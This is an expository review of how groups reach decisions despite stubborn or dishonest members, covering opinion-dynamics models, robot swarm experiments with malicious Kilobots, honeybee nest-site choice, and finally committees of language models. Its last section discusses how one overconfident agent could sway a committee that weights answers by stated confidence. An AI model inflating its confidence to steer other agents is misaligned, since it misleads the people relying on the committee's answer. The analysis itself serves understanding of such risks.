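A larger sample requires more communication. Antonic and colleagues asked whether some members could do the extra sampling for the rest. They modelled large swarms in which some members copied a single message and the others followed the majority of eight. In one set of tests, all the zealots promoted B. In another, they were opposed by zealots for A, who numbered 5% of the ordinary members.

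At q = 0.9, four zealots per 100 ordinary members hold support for A at 60% in a swarm where each ordinary member copies one message. If a fifth of the ordinary members instead follow the majority of eight messages, the equations predict that A's support rises to about 90%. These members reach A more reliably and then advertise it to the copiers. The average ordinary member reads 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 messages per update, compared with eight if everyone uses majority rule.

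Antonic and colleagues measured performance over many combinations of quality and zealot numbers, counting both the outcome and the messages members read before a decision. When all zealots promoted B, converting the first half of a copying swarm to majority rule improved performance most. Per message read, the improvement was more than three times that from converting the next 30%. Converting the last 20% raised the number of messages each member read per step from 6.6 to eight without improving the outcome. If mistakes mattered little compared with messages, a swarm of copiers was the best choice.

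These scores depend heavily on how Antonic and colleagues penalize failures. A deadlock carries a penalty of 1, while a decision for B carries a penalty of only 1 − q, so at q = 0.9 a deadlock counts as ten times worse than the wrong choice. Majority rule scores well partly because it turns deadlocks into decisions, including wrong ones. The benefit would be smaller for a group that can safely wait, or one that fears manipulation more than delay. Antonic and colleagues also started every swarm almost evenly divided, so the scores don't reflect the much stronger protection that majority rule gives an established majority for A.

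Cross-inhibition, which makes members pause before switching, improved performance when members copied single messages, but it did not work well with majority rule. When members followed the majority of eight, switching at once gave better results and required less communication. The larger sample already filters out isolated messages, so a pause mainly adds delay.

### Requiring several signals before acting

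In ordinary cross-inhibition, a single contrary message is enough to make a member undecided. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel) raises that requirement in a version of List and colleagues' honeybee model. In the paper's simulations, stop signals, the bees' contrary messages, had little effect until about a third of the swarm was sending them. The simulations mostly involved 1,000 bees choosing between sites of quality 9 and 10.

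The swarms decided faster than with ordinary cross-inhibition, and almost no bees still backed the losing site. But they chose the better site less often, because the first site to gather about a third of the swarm shut down its rival regardless of quality. The simulations included no zealots. Under this rule, a lone zealot could not stop anyone from advertising A, but it could still recruit undecided bees to B. Inflated advertising would probably do the most harm at the start, when it could bring B to the threshold before A.

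A group can also require agreement between members before it recruits anyone. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2025), in *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions*, modelled undecided members that join an option either after hearing one supporter or after meeting two who agree. Supporters give up their opinion after a while, but contrary signals do not affect them. For two equally good options, the share x of members who back one of them changes at the rate

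dx/dt = πU − x + (λ₁x + λ₂x²)U,

where π is the rate of independent discovery, λ₁ the strength of recruitment by one supporter and λ₂ the strength of recruitment by two.

If members can discover options independently and supporters recruit only individually, the group stays in deadlock. Recruitment by pairs of supporters can break the deadlock without any inhibition, because the number of pairs grows with the square of an option's share, which widens a lead. If 30% of members back one option and 20% back the other, the first has 1.5 times as many supporters but 2.25 times as many pairs.

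March-Pons and colleagues did not add zealots to this model either. If the group recruited only through pairs, a lone zealot could not persuade anyone without a partner, however often it signalled. This would protect the group only if members could tell two supporters from one supporter heard twice, which robots cannot do when their messages are anonymous.

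## Robot swarm experiments with faulty and malicious members

The equations for copying, majority rule and cross-inhibition mostly describe large groups in which every member can hear every other and nearly all already hold an opinion. Robots in a working swarm have to find the options first, and they hear only their neighbours. Antonic (2023), in *Collective resilience of heterogeneous decision makers against stubborn individuals*, points out that a robot can become a zealot without an attacker, because a broken sensor may stop it from receiving messages.

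### Attacks on a swarm that has no opinions yet

Canciani and colleagues ran the harshest tests. Their 100 simulated robots chose among two, four or six options, one of which was the best while the others shared the same lower quality. The quality ratio ranged from 0.4 to 1, and up to 20 of the robots were malicious. Because the attackers signalled at every time step, each had a gain of at least 1.

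The tests covered five decision rules. Four paired copying or majority rule with either direct switch or cross-inhibition. Under the fifth, 3-unanimity, a robot picked three messages at random and ignored them unless all three agreed.

In one set of 100 simulations, the swarm had four options with q = 0.4, and five zealot robots formed a sect that promoted the same inferior option. Under most of the rules, they were enough to make the swarm choose an option less than half as good as the best one. The two majority rules resisted the sect best.

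By contrast, the well-mixed formula predicts that five zealots with a gain of 1 would hold about 5/(1 − 0.4), or eight, of the 95 honest robots. The other 87 would back the best option, A, exceeding the quorum of 80. To take over the whole swarm, the five zealots would together have to signal as much as 57 honest supporters of A, so each would need a gain above 11.

The starting point probably explains most of the difference. The formula describes the balance a group reaches after its members have found both options and exchanged opinions for a while. Canciani and colleagues' honest robots start with no opinion and don't know how many options there are or where to find them, while the zealots advertise their option from the first step. An honest robot that meets a zealot before finding an option has no opinion to weigh against the zealot's message.

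To estimate roughly how much this head start matters, suppose that nobody has found A yet and that each honest robot adopts whatever it hears at its first update. The five zealots and their recruits then reach the quorum of 80 in about one and a half rounds. A's higher quality makes no difference, because nobody is advertising A. If the swarm kept signalling after this decision, and five robots then discovered A while the other 90 backed the sect's option, the copying equations would give A its own quorum about seven rounds later, too late to affect the decision.

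Having four options probably makes the attack stronger, because honest explorers spread out over four sites, only one of which is the best, while the sect concentrates on one. Short-range messages may also help the sect, since its first recruits can surround robots that then receive few other messages. Canciani and colleagues did not test these factors separately or attack a swarm that had already settled on A.

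They attribute the success of majority rule to the extra information it uses. This information can't help a robot that has heard only from zealots, so the benefit presumably comes later, when explorers begin to advertise other sites.

With six options and q = 0.8, contrarians, which adopt the less popular of the opinions they hear, slowed decisions, and the delays also reduced accuracy. Majority rule again did better than copying, and cross-inhibition did better than switching at once. The most resistant rule combined majority rule with cross-inhibition, and Canciani and colleagues had designed it to resist attacks. 3-unanimity failed to reach a quorum with six options even without attackers, because three random messages agree less than 3% of the time when six options have equal support, compared with 25% for two options. Having more options also made the wishy-washy robots, which change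 their opinion at every step, considerably more harmful.

Canciani and colleagues then ran 20 preliminary tests with 50 Kilobots and two options. They used only cross-inhibition, with and without majority rule, and compared swarms without attackers to swarms with five contrarians. The results agreed with the simulations. Because a contrarian opposes whichever option is ahead, these tests measured delay. They did not test whether attackers could lead real robots to the worse option, so the finding about the five zealots rests on simulation alone.

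### When some members cannot judge quality

*Zealots Attack and the Revenge of the Commons* (De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues, 2020) studied zealots that signal at the rate an honest member would. Each simulated swarm had 1,000 members, and the quality ratio ranged from 0.5 to 1. Zealots for the better option made up 1.25% of the swarm, and zealots for the worse one made up to 50%. Half the ordinary members started on each option.

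When everyone advertised in proportion to quality and copied one neighbour, the worse option won only if its zealots exceeded about 30% of the swarm. *Robot swarm democracy* (De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, puts the limit at about 10%. The follower formula suggests that both figures could be right, because the limit depends on the quality ratio. At q = 0.5, each honest-rate zealot has one follower, so zealots and their followers reach half the swarm when zealots alone are about a quarter of it. At q = 0.8, each zealot has four followers, so a tenth of the swarm is enough.

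In the 2020 study's other scenario, only the zealots could judge quality, and ordinary members advertised every site for the same length of time. The better site lost whenever it had fewer zealots, even if it was twice as good. This scenario is almost the plain voter model, in which each site's average support equals its share of the zealots. In that model, if 5% of the swarm are zealots for the worse site and 1.25% are zealots for the better one, the worse site averages 80% support.

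The zealots' accurate reports made hardly any difference. In this model, a site's quality matters mainly because it delays when a member reconsiders, and a zealot never reconsiders. With the 2021 study's settings, a zealot for the worse site advertises for about 50 of every 56 time steps, while a zealot for a site twice as good advertises for about 100 of every 106.

With majority rule, the swarm had two stable outcomes when there were few zealots. As the number of zealots grew, the swarm eventually switched abruptly to the worse option, and in the equations it stayed there even after their number fell again.

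The 2021 study mixed the two kinds of ordinary member, both of which can change their minds. Informed members advertise each option in proportion to its quality, while uninformed members advertise every option equally. In swarms that followed the majority of three and had 5% zealots for the worse option, a large enough share of informed members secured the better option if q was about 0.83 or less. With 10% zealots, q had to be about 0.71 or less. With 20%, the share of informed members made little difference.

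For swarms that copy one neighbour, the study's equations lead to a simple rule if one leaves out the short time that members spend exploring. Suppose support is exactly even. Uninformed members then split evenly and cancel out. Informed members hold on to the better option longer, so they divide between the two options in the ratio 1 to q. On average, each informed member therefore adds (1 − q)/(1 + q) to the better option's lead. To cancel out the zealots, the swarm needs

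informed members = (Z_B − Z_A) × (1 + q)/(1 − q),

where Z_B is the number of zealots for the worse option and Z_A the number for the better one. Each extra zealot for the worse option takes three informed members to offset at q = 0.5, nine at q = 0.8 and 19 at q = 0.9. The next table gives the share of ordinary members that must be informed for the better option to hold half the swarm, with 1.25% zealots on its side.

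| Quality ratio q | 5% zealots for the worse option | 10% zealots | 20% zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12% | 30% | 71% |
| 0.67 | 20% | 49% | Impossible |
| 0.80 | 36% | 89% | Impossible |
| 0.90 | 76% | Impossible | Impossible |

De Masi and colleagues also tested 20 Kilobots that copied one neighbour and 40 that followed the majority of three. Each swarm had one zealot for the better option. The worse option had one, five or nine zealots in the smaller swarm and one, nine or 19 in the larger one. When all the ordinary robots were informed, the smaller swarm could still favour a much better option against five zealots. It had 14 informed robots, which fits the rule's requirement of 12 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.67 it would have needed 20.

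The robots' results under majority rule are harder to interpret. With few zealots, average support for the worse option was about 40%, but the equations predict that each run ends near one extreme or the other. If so, an average over a handful of runs doesn't describe any of them. The ordinary robots were either all informed or all uninformed, so only simulations and equations support the effect of a partly informed swarm.

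Each Kilobot in these tests broadcast an identification number along with its opinion, so listeners counted each robot only once per advertising period. Unlike the anonymous attackers in Canciani and colleagues' simulations, a zealot could not gain influence by sending more messages.

### Why uninformed fish had the opposite effect

Uninformed members strengthened the zealots in robot swarms. By contrast, *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues, 2011) found that uninformed fish weakened an opinionated minority.

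Couzin and colleagues trained six golden shiners, a schooling fish, to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one. Shiners naturally prefer yellow, so the five had the stronger preference. On their own, the 11 fish mostly followed the minority to yellow. When the researchers added five or ten untrained fish, the school increasingly went to blue, the majority's target. They ran 18 trials at each group size. In a control experiment, the majority was trained to swim to yellow, and the school went there in 12 of 18 trials with no untrained fish, 16 with five and 11 with ten. The untrained fish had no significant effect in the control.

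Couzin and colleagues' models suggest that this happens because individuals with stronger preferences are harder to influence, as if partly stubborn. Uninformed individuals lack this resistance and tend to adopt whatever opinion seems most common around them, which amplifies even a lead of six to five. In the simulations, the benefit peaked at a certain number of uninformed individuals, then slowly declined as random movement took over.

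De Masi and colleagues consider their results equivalent to these, and they are in one respect, because uninformed members in both studies shift control towards the side with more committed supporters. That side was the majority of six among the fish, but the zealots for the worse option in the robot swarms. The studies also judge success differently, since Couzin and colleagues ask whether the majority gets its way and De Masi and colleagues ask whether the better option wins. Couzin and colleagues state that uninformed individuals inhibit a strong minority whatever the merits of its view. If the five fish had known about a predator near the blue target, the untrained fish would have made the school's decision worse.

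The comparison is limited because the fish respond to what most of their neighbours do, while a robot that copies one neighbour passes on opinions in proportion to how often it hears them and does not amplify a small lead. A loud misreporter would also differ from a stubborn fish because it signals more often than the others. Uninformed members can dilute its influence if they count supporters, but if they count anonymous messages, a robot that signals five times as often has the same weight as five robots.

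### Faulty robots and a third belief state

Crosscombe's 2017 thesis, *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, describes the largest of these robot tests, which involved random faults. In it, 400 Kilobots moved at random and chose between options of quality 9 and 7, which makes q about 0.78. Each robot received the quality of its chosen option immediately, without visiting a site, and advertised the option for a time that matched its quality. This shortened a run to about four minutes, compared with 90 minutes in an earlier Kilobot study.

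In some runs, 10% of the robots malfunctioned. They ignored their neighbours, picked a belief at random at every update, and then signalled at the honest rate for the option they had picked. These robots are wrong about half the time, but they don't overstate an option's quality or consistently favour one option.

Crosscombe compared the weighted voter model with a rule that has a third, uncertain belief. The rule works like cross-inhibition, except that uncertain robots also broadcast their uncertainty, which does not change any other robot's belief.

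| Result | Weighted voter model | With an uncertain belief |
|---|---|---|
| Kilobots, no faults: updates until the swarm settled | About 240 | About 800 |
| Kilobots, 10% faulty: working robots choosing the better option | 86.5% | 99.7% |
| Simulation, 10% faulty: average belief in the better option (0 to 1) | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Simulation, 50% faulty: average belief in the better option | 0.67 | 0.83 |

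The Kilobot figures are averages of ten runs. At about four updates per second, the uncertain belief raised the time to settle from one minute to more than three.

The first model's loss is close to what theory predicts. A faulty robot picks an option at random but advertises the better one for longer, so 40 faulty robots act on average like 22 or 23 zealots for the better option and 17 or 18 for the worse one. With those numbers, the well-mixed copying equations predict that about 87% of the working robots will favor the better option. The prediction would fall to about 61% if all 40 consistently promoted the worse option at the honest rate, so random faults are a much milder test than a sect of the same size.

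The comparison was also slightly unequal because, in the thesis, faulty robots in the second model could pick the uncertain belief, so they spent about a third of their time broadcasting something harmless. Crosscombe's short account of the experiments, Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017), mentions only the two definite beliefs. Whether faulty robots can be uncertain matters little. In the well-mixed equations, the second model puts about 98.5% of working robots on the better option if they can and about 97.7% if they can't.

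The advantage was less consistent with more options. In simulations with five options, the uncertain belief did worse than copying when at most about 15% of the robots were faulty. Crosscombe suggests that the slower rule had not finished converging when the runs ended. The thesis leaves to future work the cases where robots always broadcast the same belief or deliberately broadcast the wrong one.

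### Inflation alone and a single misreporter

The next table compares the bad or uninformed members in these experiments.

| Members | Option they back | Response to others | Signalling | Number tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sect (Canciani and colleagues) | One inferior option | None | Every step | 5 of 100 in the main simulated case |
| Contrarians (Canciani and colleagues) | The less popular one | Oppose the majority | Every step | 5 of 50 Kilobots |
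| Wishy-washy robots (Canciani and colleagues) | A new one at every step | None | Every step | Up to 20 of 100, simulated |
| Zealots (De Masi and colleagues) | Mostly the worse one | None | Honest rate | 1 to 19 Kilobots for the worse option |
| Uninformed members (De Masi and colleagues) | Either | Change their minds normally | Same for every option | None or all of the ordinary Kilobots |
| Opinionated fish (Couzin and colleagues) | The minority's target | Resist influence | No separate signal | 5 of 11 to 21 |
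| Faulty robots (Crosscombe) | Random | None | Honest rate | 40 of 400 Kilobots |

None of these experiments varies inflation alone. Canciani and colleagues' attackers all signal at the same maximum rate, and no matching sect signals at the honest rate, so the effect of exaggeration can't be separated from the effect of stubbornness.

The uninformed members come closest, because they misreport quality but can still be persuaded. They advertise the better site for only as long as the worse one deserves. In the copying equations, the long-run result would be the same if they instead exaggerated the worse site by advertising both for as long as the better one deserves. Without zealots, a very large swarm would still settle on the better site, though more slowly, as long as some members reported honestly. This suggests that exaggeration up to the normal maximum mainly delays a large copying swarm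 if the misreporters can change their minds, but no robot experiment has tested that prediction.

Tests with exactly one bad member are also rare. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo proposed a blockchain-based defence in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology in a Swarm Robotics Collective Decision Making Scenario* (2018) because one or more Byzantine robots may be enough to make a swarm's coordination fail. But Reina and colleagues used at least two zealots per side in their Kilobot tests, and Zakir and colleagues used none in theirs. De Masi and colleagues included swarms with a single zealot for the worse option, but each also had a zealot for the better one. None of these robot experiments tested one unopposed robot that exaggerates, with the size of the exaggeration as the only variable.

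## How honeybee swarms check a scout's report

Honeybee scouts often dance far more or far less than a site deserves, yet their swarms usually choose well. In late spring, a queen leaves her hive with about two-thirds of its workers, and they cluster on a nearby branch. Seeley and Visscher describe how several hundred scouts search for cavities, and the dozen or so that find suitable ones return to perform waggle dances, which tell other scouts where to fly. The scouts that follow these directions inspect the cavity and may then dance for it too. Each scout's dances get shorter from trip to trip, and scouts from rival sites interrupt one another. The search ends when enough scouts are present at one site. Each of these steps limits the effect of an exaggerated dance in a different way.

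Most of the field evidence comes from Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine. The island has few trees, so there are few natural cavities to compete with wooden nest boxes. Researchers brought over swarms of about 8,000 bees and offered them good boxes of 40 litres and mediocre ones of 15 litres. A smaller hive holds less honey, and unpublished data in *Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee* put a colony's chance of surviving the winter at 28% in a 15-litre hive, compared with 74% in a 40-litre one.

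### How well a dance reflects a site

A waggle dance consists of repeated circuits, each with one waggle run and a return to the starting point. Seeley and Buhrman filmed scouts from a good and a mediocre box dancing side by side on two swarms, and swapped the boxes' positions halfway through. Dances for the good box averaged 38 waggle runs on one swarm and 35 on the other, compared with 14 and 13 for the mediocre box. Scouts from the good box danced about twice as long and produced waggle runs at a rate about a third to two-fifths higher. Recruits seem to pick a dancer to follow at random, so a site's share of recruits should match its share of the waggle runs. A scout could therefore exaggerate by dancing longer or faster.

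A single scout's dance is a poor guide to a site's quality. *Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee* describes seven trials in 2007 in which observers marked the first few scouts to reach each of two boxes and counted every circuit they danced. The 41 scouts from the good box averaged 89 circuits (standard deviation 93), and the 37 from the mediocre box averaged 29 (standard deviation 49). When the researchers randomly paired one scout from each box, the scout from the good box danced more circuits in 81% of pairings. When they compared groups of six, the good box received more dancing in all 40 comparisons.

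Scouts also seem to exaggerate their reports when they are the first to find a site. After their first visit, 12 of the 14 discoverers danced, compared with only 35 of the 64 later visitors. On their first return, discoverers of the mediocre box averaged 43 dance circuits, slightly more than the average of 39 that later visitors danced for the good box. However, each box had only seven discoverers, and the differences in dance length between discoverers and later visitors were not statistically significant.

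This enthusiasm helps because a swarm overlooks any site that no scout advertises. Seeley and Buhrman gave five swarms a choice of one good box and four mediocre ones. Four swarms chose the good box, including one whose scouts found it nearly four hours after finding a mediocre box. In the fifth swarm, neither of the two scouts that found the good box danced for it, and the swarm chose a mediocre box. Recruits can correct a dance that is too strong by visiting the site, but they aren't directed to a site that no scout dances for.

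### Recruits inspect the site themselves

A recruit who follows an exaggerated dance still has to visit the site before she dances for it. In the 2007 trials, scouts spent about 15 minutes on their first visit to either box. On their first return, 76% of the scouts from the good box danced, compared with 43% of those from the mediocre box. Excluding the discoverers, scouts averaged 39 dance circuits for the good box and 14 for the mediocre one.

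A recruit to the mediocre box therefore does only about a third as much advertising as a recruit to the good one. If total circuits measure quality, q is about 0.33, and by the follower formula for copying groups, a scout that never stopped dancing would have only about 1.5 followers per unit of gain. This estimate assumes that recruits judge a site independently of how strongly another bee advertised it, which the trials did not test.

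One strong dance can still attract many bees to a site. On 17 July 2007, the scouts that had discovered the two boxes returned to the swarm within three minutes of each other, but only the one from the good box danced. She performed 162 circuits in about six minutes. By the time she finished, 23 bees were outside her box and none were outside the mediocre one 40 metres away. Her recruits could not confirm the box's quality until they arrived.

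None of these studies planted a false dance in a swarm. The closest test was a set of trials in which Seeley and Buhrman enlarged the entrance of a good box from 15 to 60 square centimetres while scouts were visiting it. Bees dislike large entrances, so the scouts' earlier dances now overstated the site's quality. In one trial, the number of scouts at the box dropped sharply at once, and the number at a mediocre box began to climb. Within an hour, the swarm took off towards the mediocre box. Recruits may not have been the only bees to notice the change, because the original dancers also returned to the enlarged entrance.

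### Dances fade from trip to trip

Scouts can give up a losing site without being persuaded to. In observations of six swarms, 23 of 27 scouts that first danced for such a site stopped before they followed a dance for any other. Each scout's dancing seems to decline on its own. In the 2007 trials, the number of dance circuits fell by an average of 17.2 each time a scout returned to the swarm, close to the 15.7 that an earlier study found.

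Of the 51 marked scouts that danced, 24 danced after only one trip, and one danced after more than four. Scouts from the good box danced over a period of 28 minutes on average and 106 minutes at most. After returning without dancing, a scout made on average fewer than one more visit to the site. A swarm usually takes several hours to decide, so even an enthusiastic scout, unlike a zealot, is active for only part of that time.

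The decline limits stubbornness, but it can magnify an exaggerated first dance. At the average rate of decline, a scout that starts with 40 circuits dances about 68 in total over three trips, while one that starts with 80 dances about 228 over five. Doubling the first dance more than triples the total because it also adds trips. These totals are only a rough guide, since real scouts vary in how quickly they stop.

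The fading still seems to improve decisions overall. *Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee* discusses an earlier simulation in which swarms whose scouts did not lose enthusiasm decided faster but made more mistakes, because early enthusiasm for a poor site had no time to die away.

### Rival scouts interrupt the dance

A scout can also end another bee's dance with a stop signal, a brief vibration she delivers by butting the dancer with her head. Experiments published in 2012 showed that scouts use these signals while choosing a nest. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers on two swarms, 23 received a total of 109 signals from 40 different bees. These dancers stopped about 36 seconds after their first signal. One signal rarely stopped a dance immediately, but several made the dancer more likely to stop.

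The researchers gave two swarms a choice between identical boxes and marked the scouts from each box with a different colour. While the swarms were still choosing, 213 of the 237 stop signals from marked scouts went to dancers for the other box. During this phase, 66% of dancers received stop signals when there were two boxes, compared with 26% in further trials with only one box.

An exaggerating scout is probably more exposed to stop signals, since a longer dance gives her rivals more time to reach her. A six-minute dance lasts about five times as long as the average dance in the recordings. But the signals depend on which site a dancer supports, and a scout that has visited only her own site cannot tell whether a rival's dance is accurate. Stop signals can therefore cut short honest dances too, and a dishonest scout could presumably use them against supporters of a better site.

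The two boxes in the 2012 experiments were identical, so the experiments could not show whether stop signals help the better site win. In the accompanying model, enough stop signalling between rival groups prevents deadlock between equal sites, and the better site should win if the sites differ enough in quality.

### A headcount at the nest site ends the search

At the site, scouts decide that the search is over when they sense about 10 to 20 bees at the entrance, or something closely related to that number. This protects the swarm from exaggeration because one scout can dance as much as several bees but can add only one to the count at the entrance. The quorum therefore resembles an equal vote, although dances affect which bees come to the site.

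Recruits still inspecting a poor site may also add to the count. If each stays for 15 minutes, the dancers would have to send about one recruit per minute to keep 15 there. The 162-circuit dance on 17 July attracted bees faster than that for a few minutes, and the resulting crowd of 23 was larger than a typical quorum. Yet observers were still recording scouts' returns to the swarm two hours later, so a brief surge does not seem enough to end the search.

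After a swarm reaches its quorum, scouts send stop signals to dancers for either site, including their own. In the two-box experiments, scouts sent 185 signals to dancers for the other box and 210 to dancers for their own box. These signals help gather the scouts for departure, but they also make it harder for a late report of a better site to change the decision.

### A model that separates following from copying

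Field experiments cannot easily make scouts stop inspecting sites, but a simulation can. List and colleagues modelled 200 scouts choosing among five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. A scout that is not dancing finds site j, and starts dancing for it in the next period, with probability

p_j = (1 − λ)π_j + λf_j.

Here π_j is the chance that a scout finds site j without help, f_j is the share of scouts dancing for that site, and λ is how much scouts rely on dances to choose where to fly. List and colleagues set π_j to 5% for every site, so a scout that searched without help found nothing 75% of the time.

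A second number, μ, is the probability that a scout copies a dance without judging the site. Scouts that judge the site themselves dance for a time proportional to its quality, with some random error. Scouts that copy, called mimicking bees, dance for any site as if it were the best. In the model, a scout can therefore follow a dance to a site without copying the other bee's opinion of it.

List and colleagues first set μ to 0, so every scout judged for herself, and ran each setting 250 times. They counted a site as a clear winner when it had more than twice as many dancers as any other site and over 20% of all scouts were dancing.

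| Reliance on dances (λ) | Clear wins for the best site, accurate scouts | Clear wins for the best site, noisy scouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 246 of 250 | 199 of 250 |
| 0.5 | 104 of 250 | 94 of 250 |
| 0.2 | 11 of 250 | 7 of 250 |

Almost all the other runs ended without a clear winner. Even with noisy scouts, the second-best site won clearly in only five runs at λ = 0.8. Following dances concentrated the scouts on the best site, and judging sites independently kept them from reinforcing each other's errors. But at λ = 1, scouts visited only sites that others were already advertising, so they could not discover new ones.

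When every scout copied without judging (μ = 1), the swarm still reached agreement, but chance determined which site it chose. In one run, support quickly gathered behind the site of quality 5, the second worst. The best site won consistently even when some scouts copied, as long as enough others judged for themselves.

### Adding one bee that never stops dancing

The bees in List and colleagues' model make random errors, but none of them lies. The equations in March-Pons, Ferrero and Miguel (2024), in *Consensus formation and relative stimulus perception in quality-sensitive, interdependent agent systems*, make it possible to estimate what one persistent misreporter would do. They describe the average share of scouts dancing for each site:

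df_j/dt = f_0[(1 − λ)π_j + λf_j] − r_j f_j,

where f_0 is the share of scouts not dancing and r_j is the rate at which dancers for site j stop. That rate is μ/K + (1 − μ)/q_j, where q_j is the site's quality and K is the quality that copying scouts dance for, here 10.

In this model, a bee can exaggerate only by dancing for longer, because every dancer counts equally in each period. At the extreme, it never stops. The next table shows the long-run solution for List and colleagues' five sites when scouts judge for themselves, with and without one extra bee that dances permanently for the second-best site. The counts exclude the extra bee.

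| Reliance on dances (λ) | Dancers for the best and second-best sites | The same with one permanent dancer for the second-best site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 147 and 19 | 140 and 27 |
| 0.5 | 92 and 43 | 89 and 47 |
| 0.2 | 52 and 41 | 52 and 42 |

The permanent dancer gains the most followers when scouts rely heavily on dances, but the best site's lead is also largest then. At λ = 0.5, the best site normally has just over twice as many dancers as its rival. One permanent dancer lowers the ratio to about 1.9, which leaves the best site ahead but makes the swarm indecisive, because on average it no longer meets the test for a clear win.

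Independent judgement matters much more when the misreporter promotes a poor site. At λ = 0.8, a bee that dances permanently for the site of quality 5 gains about one follower if the others judge for themselves, but about 10 on average if they all copy without judging.

### The cost of relying on others

March-Pons and colleagues examined the effects of following dances in more detail, mostly with two sites of quality 7 and 10. When bees relied more on dances, the swarm reached a stronger consensus on the better site but took longer to settle. When both sites were easier to find, the swarm settled sooner but with a weaker consensus, because bees kept finding the worse site on their own and supporting it.

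Following dances was especially useful when the better site was hard to find. If scouts have a 25% chance of finding the worse site and a 5% chance of finding the better one, the swarm splits about evenly in the equations at λ = 0.5. When scouts rely more on dances, at λ = 0.9, about 83% of them dance for the better site. Once a few scouts have found it, their longer dances can make up for how hard it is to find.

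Copying without judgement weakens this advantage. March-Pons and colleagues found that when scouts copy more often (a higher μ), they must rely more on dances for the swarm to reach the same consensus. Copying has an effect even if scouts ignore dances when choosing where to fly. In that case, without copying, a site of quality 10 has twice as many dancers as an equally easy-to-find rival of quality 5. If scouts copy half the time, the rival's quality has to be as low as 3.3 to produce the same ratio, because copying makes the dances more similar in length.

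In the model, signals only recruit, and a swarm that relies heavily on them can be slow but accurate. Adding stop signals, which silence other scouts, can reverse this trade-off. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (Reina, Bose and colleagues, 2018) analysed a model in which more signalling made decisions faster but less accurate, because the first sites that scouts discovered could quickly gain support and suppress support for other sites.

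### Protection against error and against deceit

Scouts have little reason to lie about a nest they will all share, so List and colleagues assume that every bee judges sites by the same standard. The field studies show how swarms cope with noisy reports, missed discoveries and changes in a site, but not how they would cope with a scout that wanted them to choose badly.

Some of the safeguards should work whatever the misreporter's motive. A recruit can find that a cavity is too small whether the dancer lied or made a mistake, and a dishonest scout still counts as only one bee at the entrance. Safeguards that depend on the dancer's own behaviour are less reliable. A deceitful scout might keep dancing instead of letting its dance fade, and stop signals would not silence a scout that ignored them.

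Researchers could test these expectations by planting a false dance and varying its strength and duration while keeping the site the same. They would also need to track the recruits to see whether a stronger dance only brings more of them to a poor site or also makes them more willing to dance for it.

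## What one overconfident AI agent does to a committee of models

A honeybee recruit has to inspect a site before she dances for it. Similarly, a language model on a committee could check another model's answer by working through the question again. Some committee designs skip this check and use each model's stated confidence to decide which answer counts.

### How committees of models use confidence

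Developers put one question to several models, or several copies of the same model, and combine the answers. The models often debate first. Each one answers, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and can revise its own answer over a few rounds. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that most designs reach a final answer by majority vote, by making one model the judge, or by continuing the debate until all the models agree.

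A committee can weight the final votes by confidence, show each model its colleagues' confidence during the debate, or adopt the most confident answer. In *Roundtable Policy*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared the first two methods with versions that ignore confidence. They used two tests, ScienceEval, which has nine kinds of science question, and ScienceNarrative, in which the models write research proposals. A panel of language models graded the results, and the table gives each method's average improvement over a single model.

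| Method | ScienceEval | ScienceNarrative |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Debate | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Debate with confidence shown | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 11.0% |

Weighting the votes by confidence made little difference, and on the science questions it did slightly worse than counting them equally. Showing confidence during a debate helped more, mainly with the proposals.

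Roundtable Policy, Yao and colleagues' own method, had the largest gains of the five, but it bases its weights on graders' scores of each model's earlier answers, not on self-reports. Another model sees all the proposals and these scores, then writes the final answer. With only one round of past grades, the method did worse than the average single model. The 13% is also a gain over a typical member. On eight of the nine kinds of question, Roundtable Policy scored 1.4 to 6.2 points higher than the best single model for that kind, but on biology it scored below eight of the nine models. None of the models in these comparisons had instructions to mislead the others.

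### How well models judge their own answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the calibration of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered 200 four-option questions three times and stated a probability of being right. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875.

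Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and honestly reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. It mostly reported confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%.

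Having well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models on the same committee is a problem in itself, because when two models both state 90% confidence, one may be right much more often than the other. If the committee compares their stated confidence without adjusting for calibration, it favours the model that overstates its confidence.

Some models state nearly the same high confidence whether they are right or wrong. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports the confidence that models stated before a debate in 24,500 answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Their stated confidence averaged 99.5% for right answers and 97.2% for wrong ones, but only 75% of the answers were right. The typical member of a committee of such models therefore misreports its confidence without any intent to deceive.

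If votes were weighted by confidence, the average wrong vote would count 98% as much as the average right one, so the result would hardly differ from an equal vote. Log-odds weights would widen the gap, giving 3.5 to the wrong vote and 5.2 to the right one, but three wrong votes would still narrowly beat two right ones.

Overconfident estimates can still be useful if they rank answers in the right order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and then estimate its chance on each. An audit left 87 problems. When one conjecture the model settled was paired with one it did not, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

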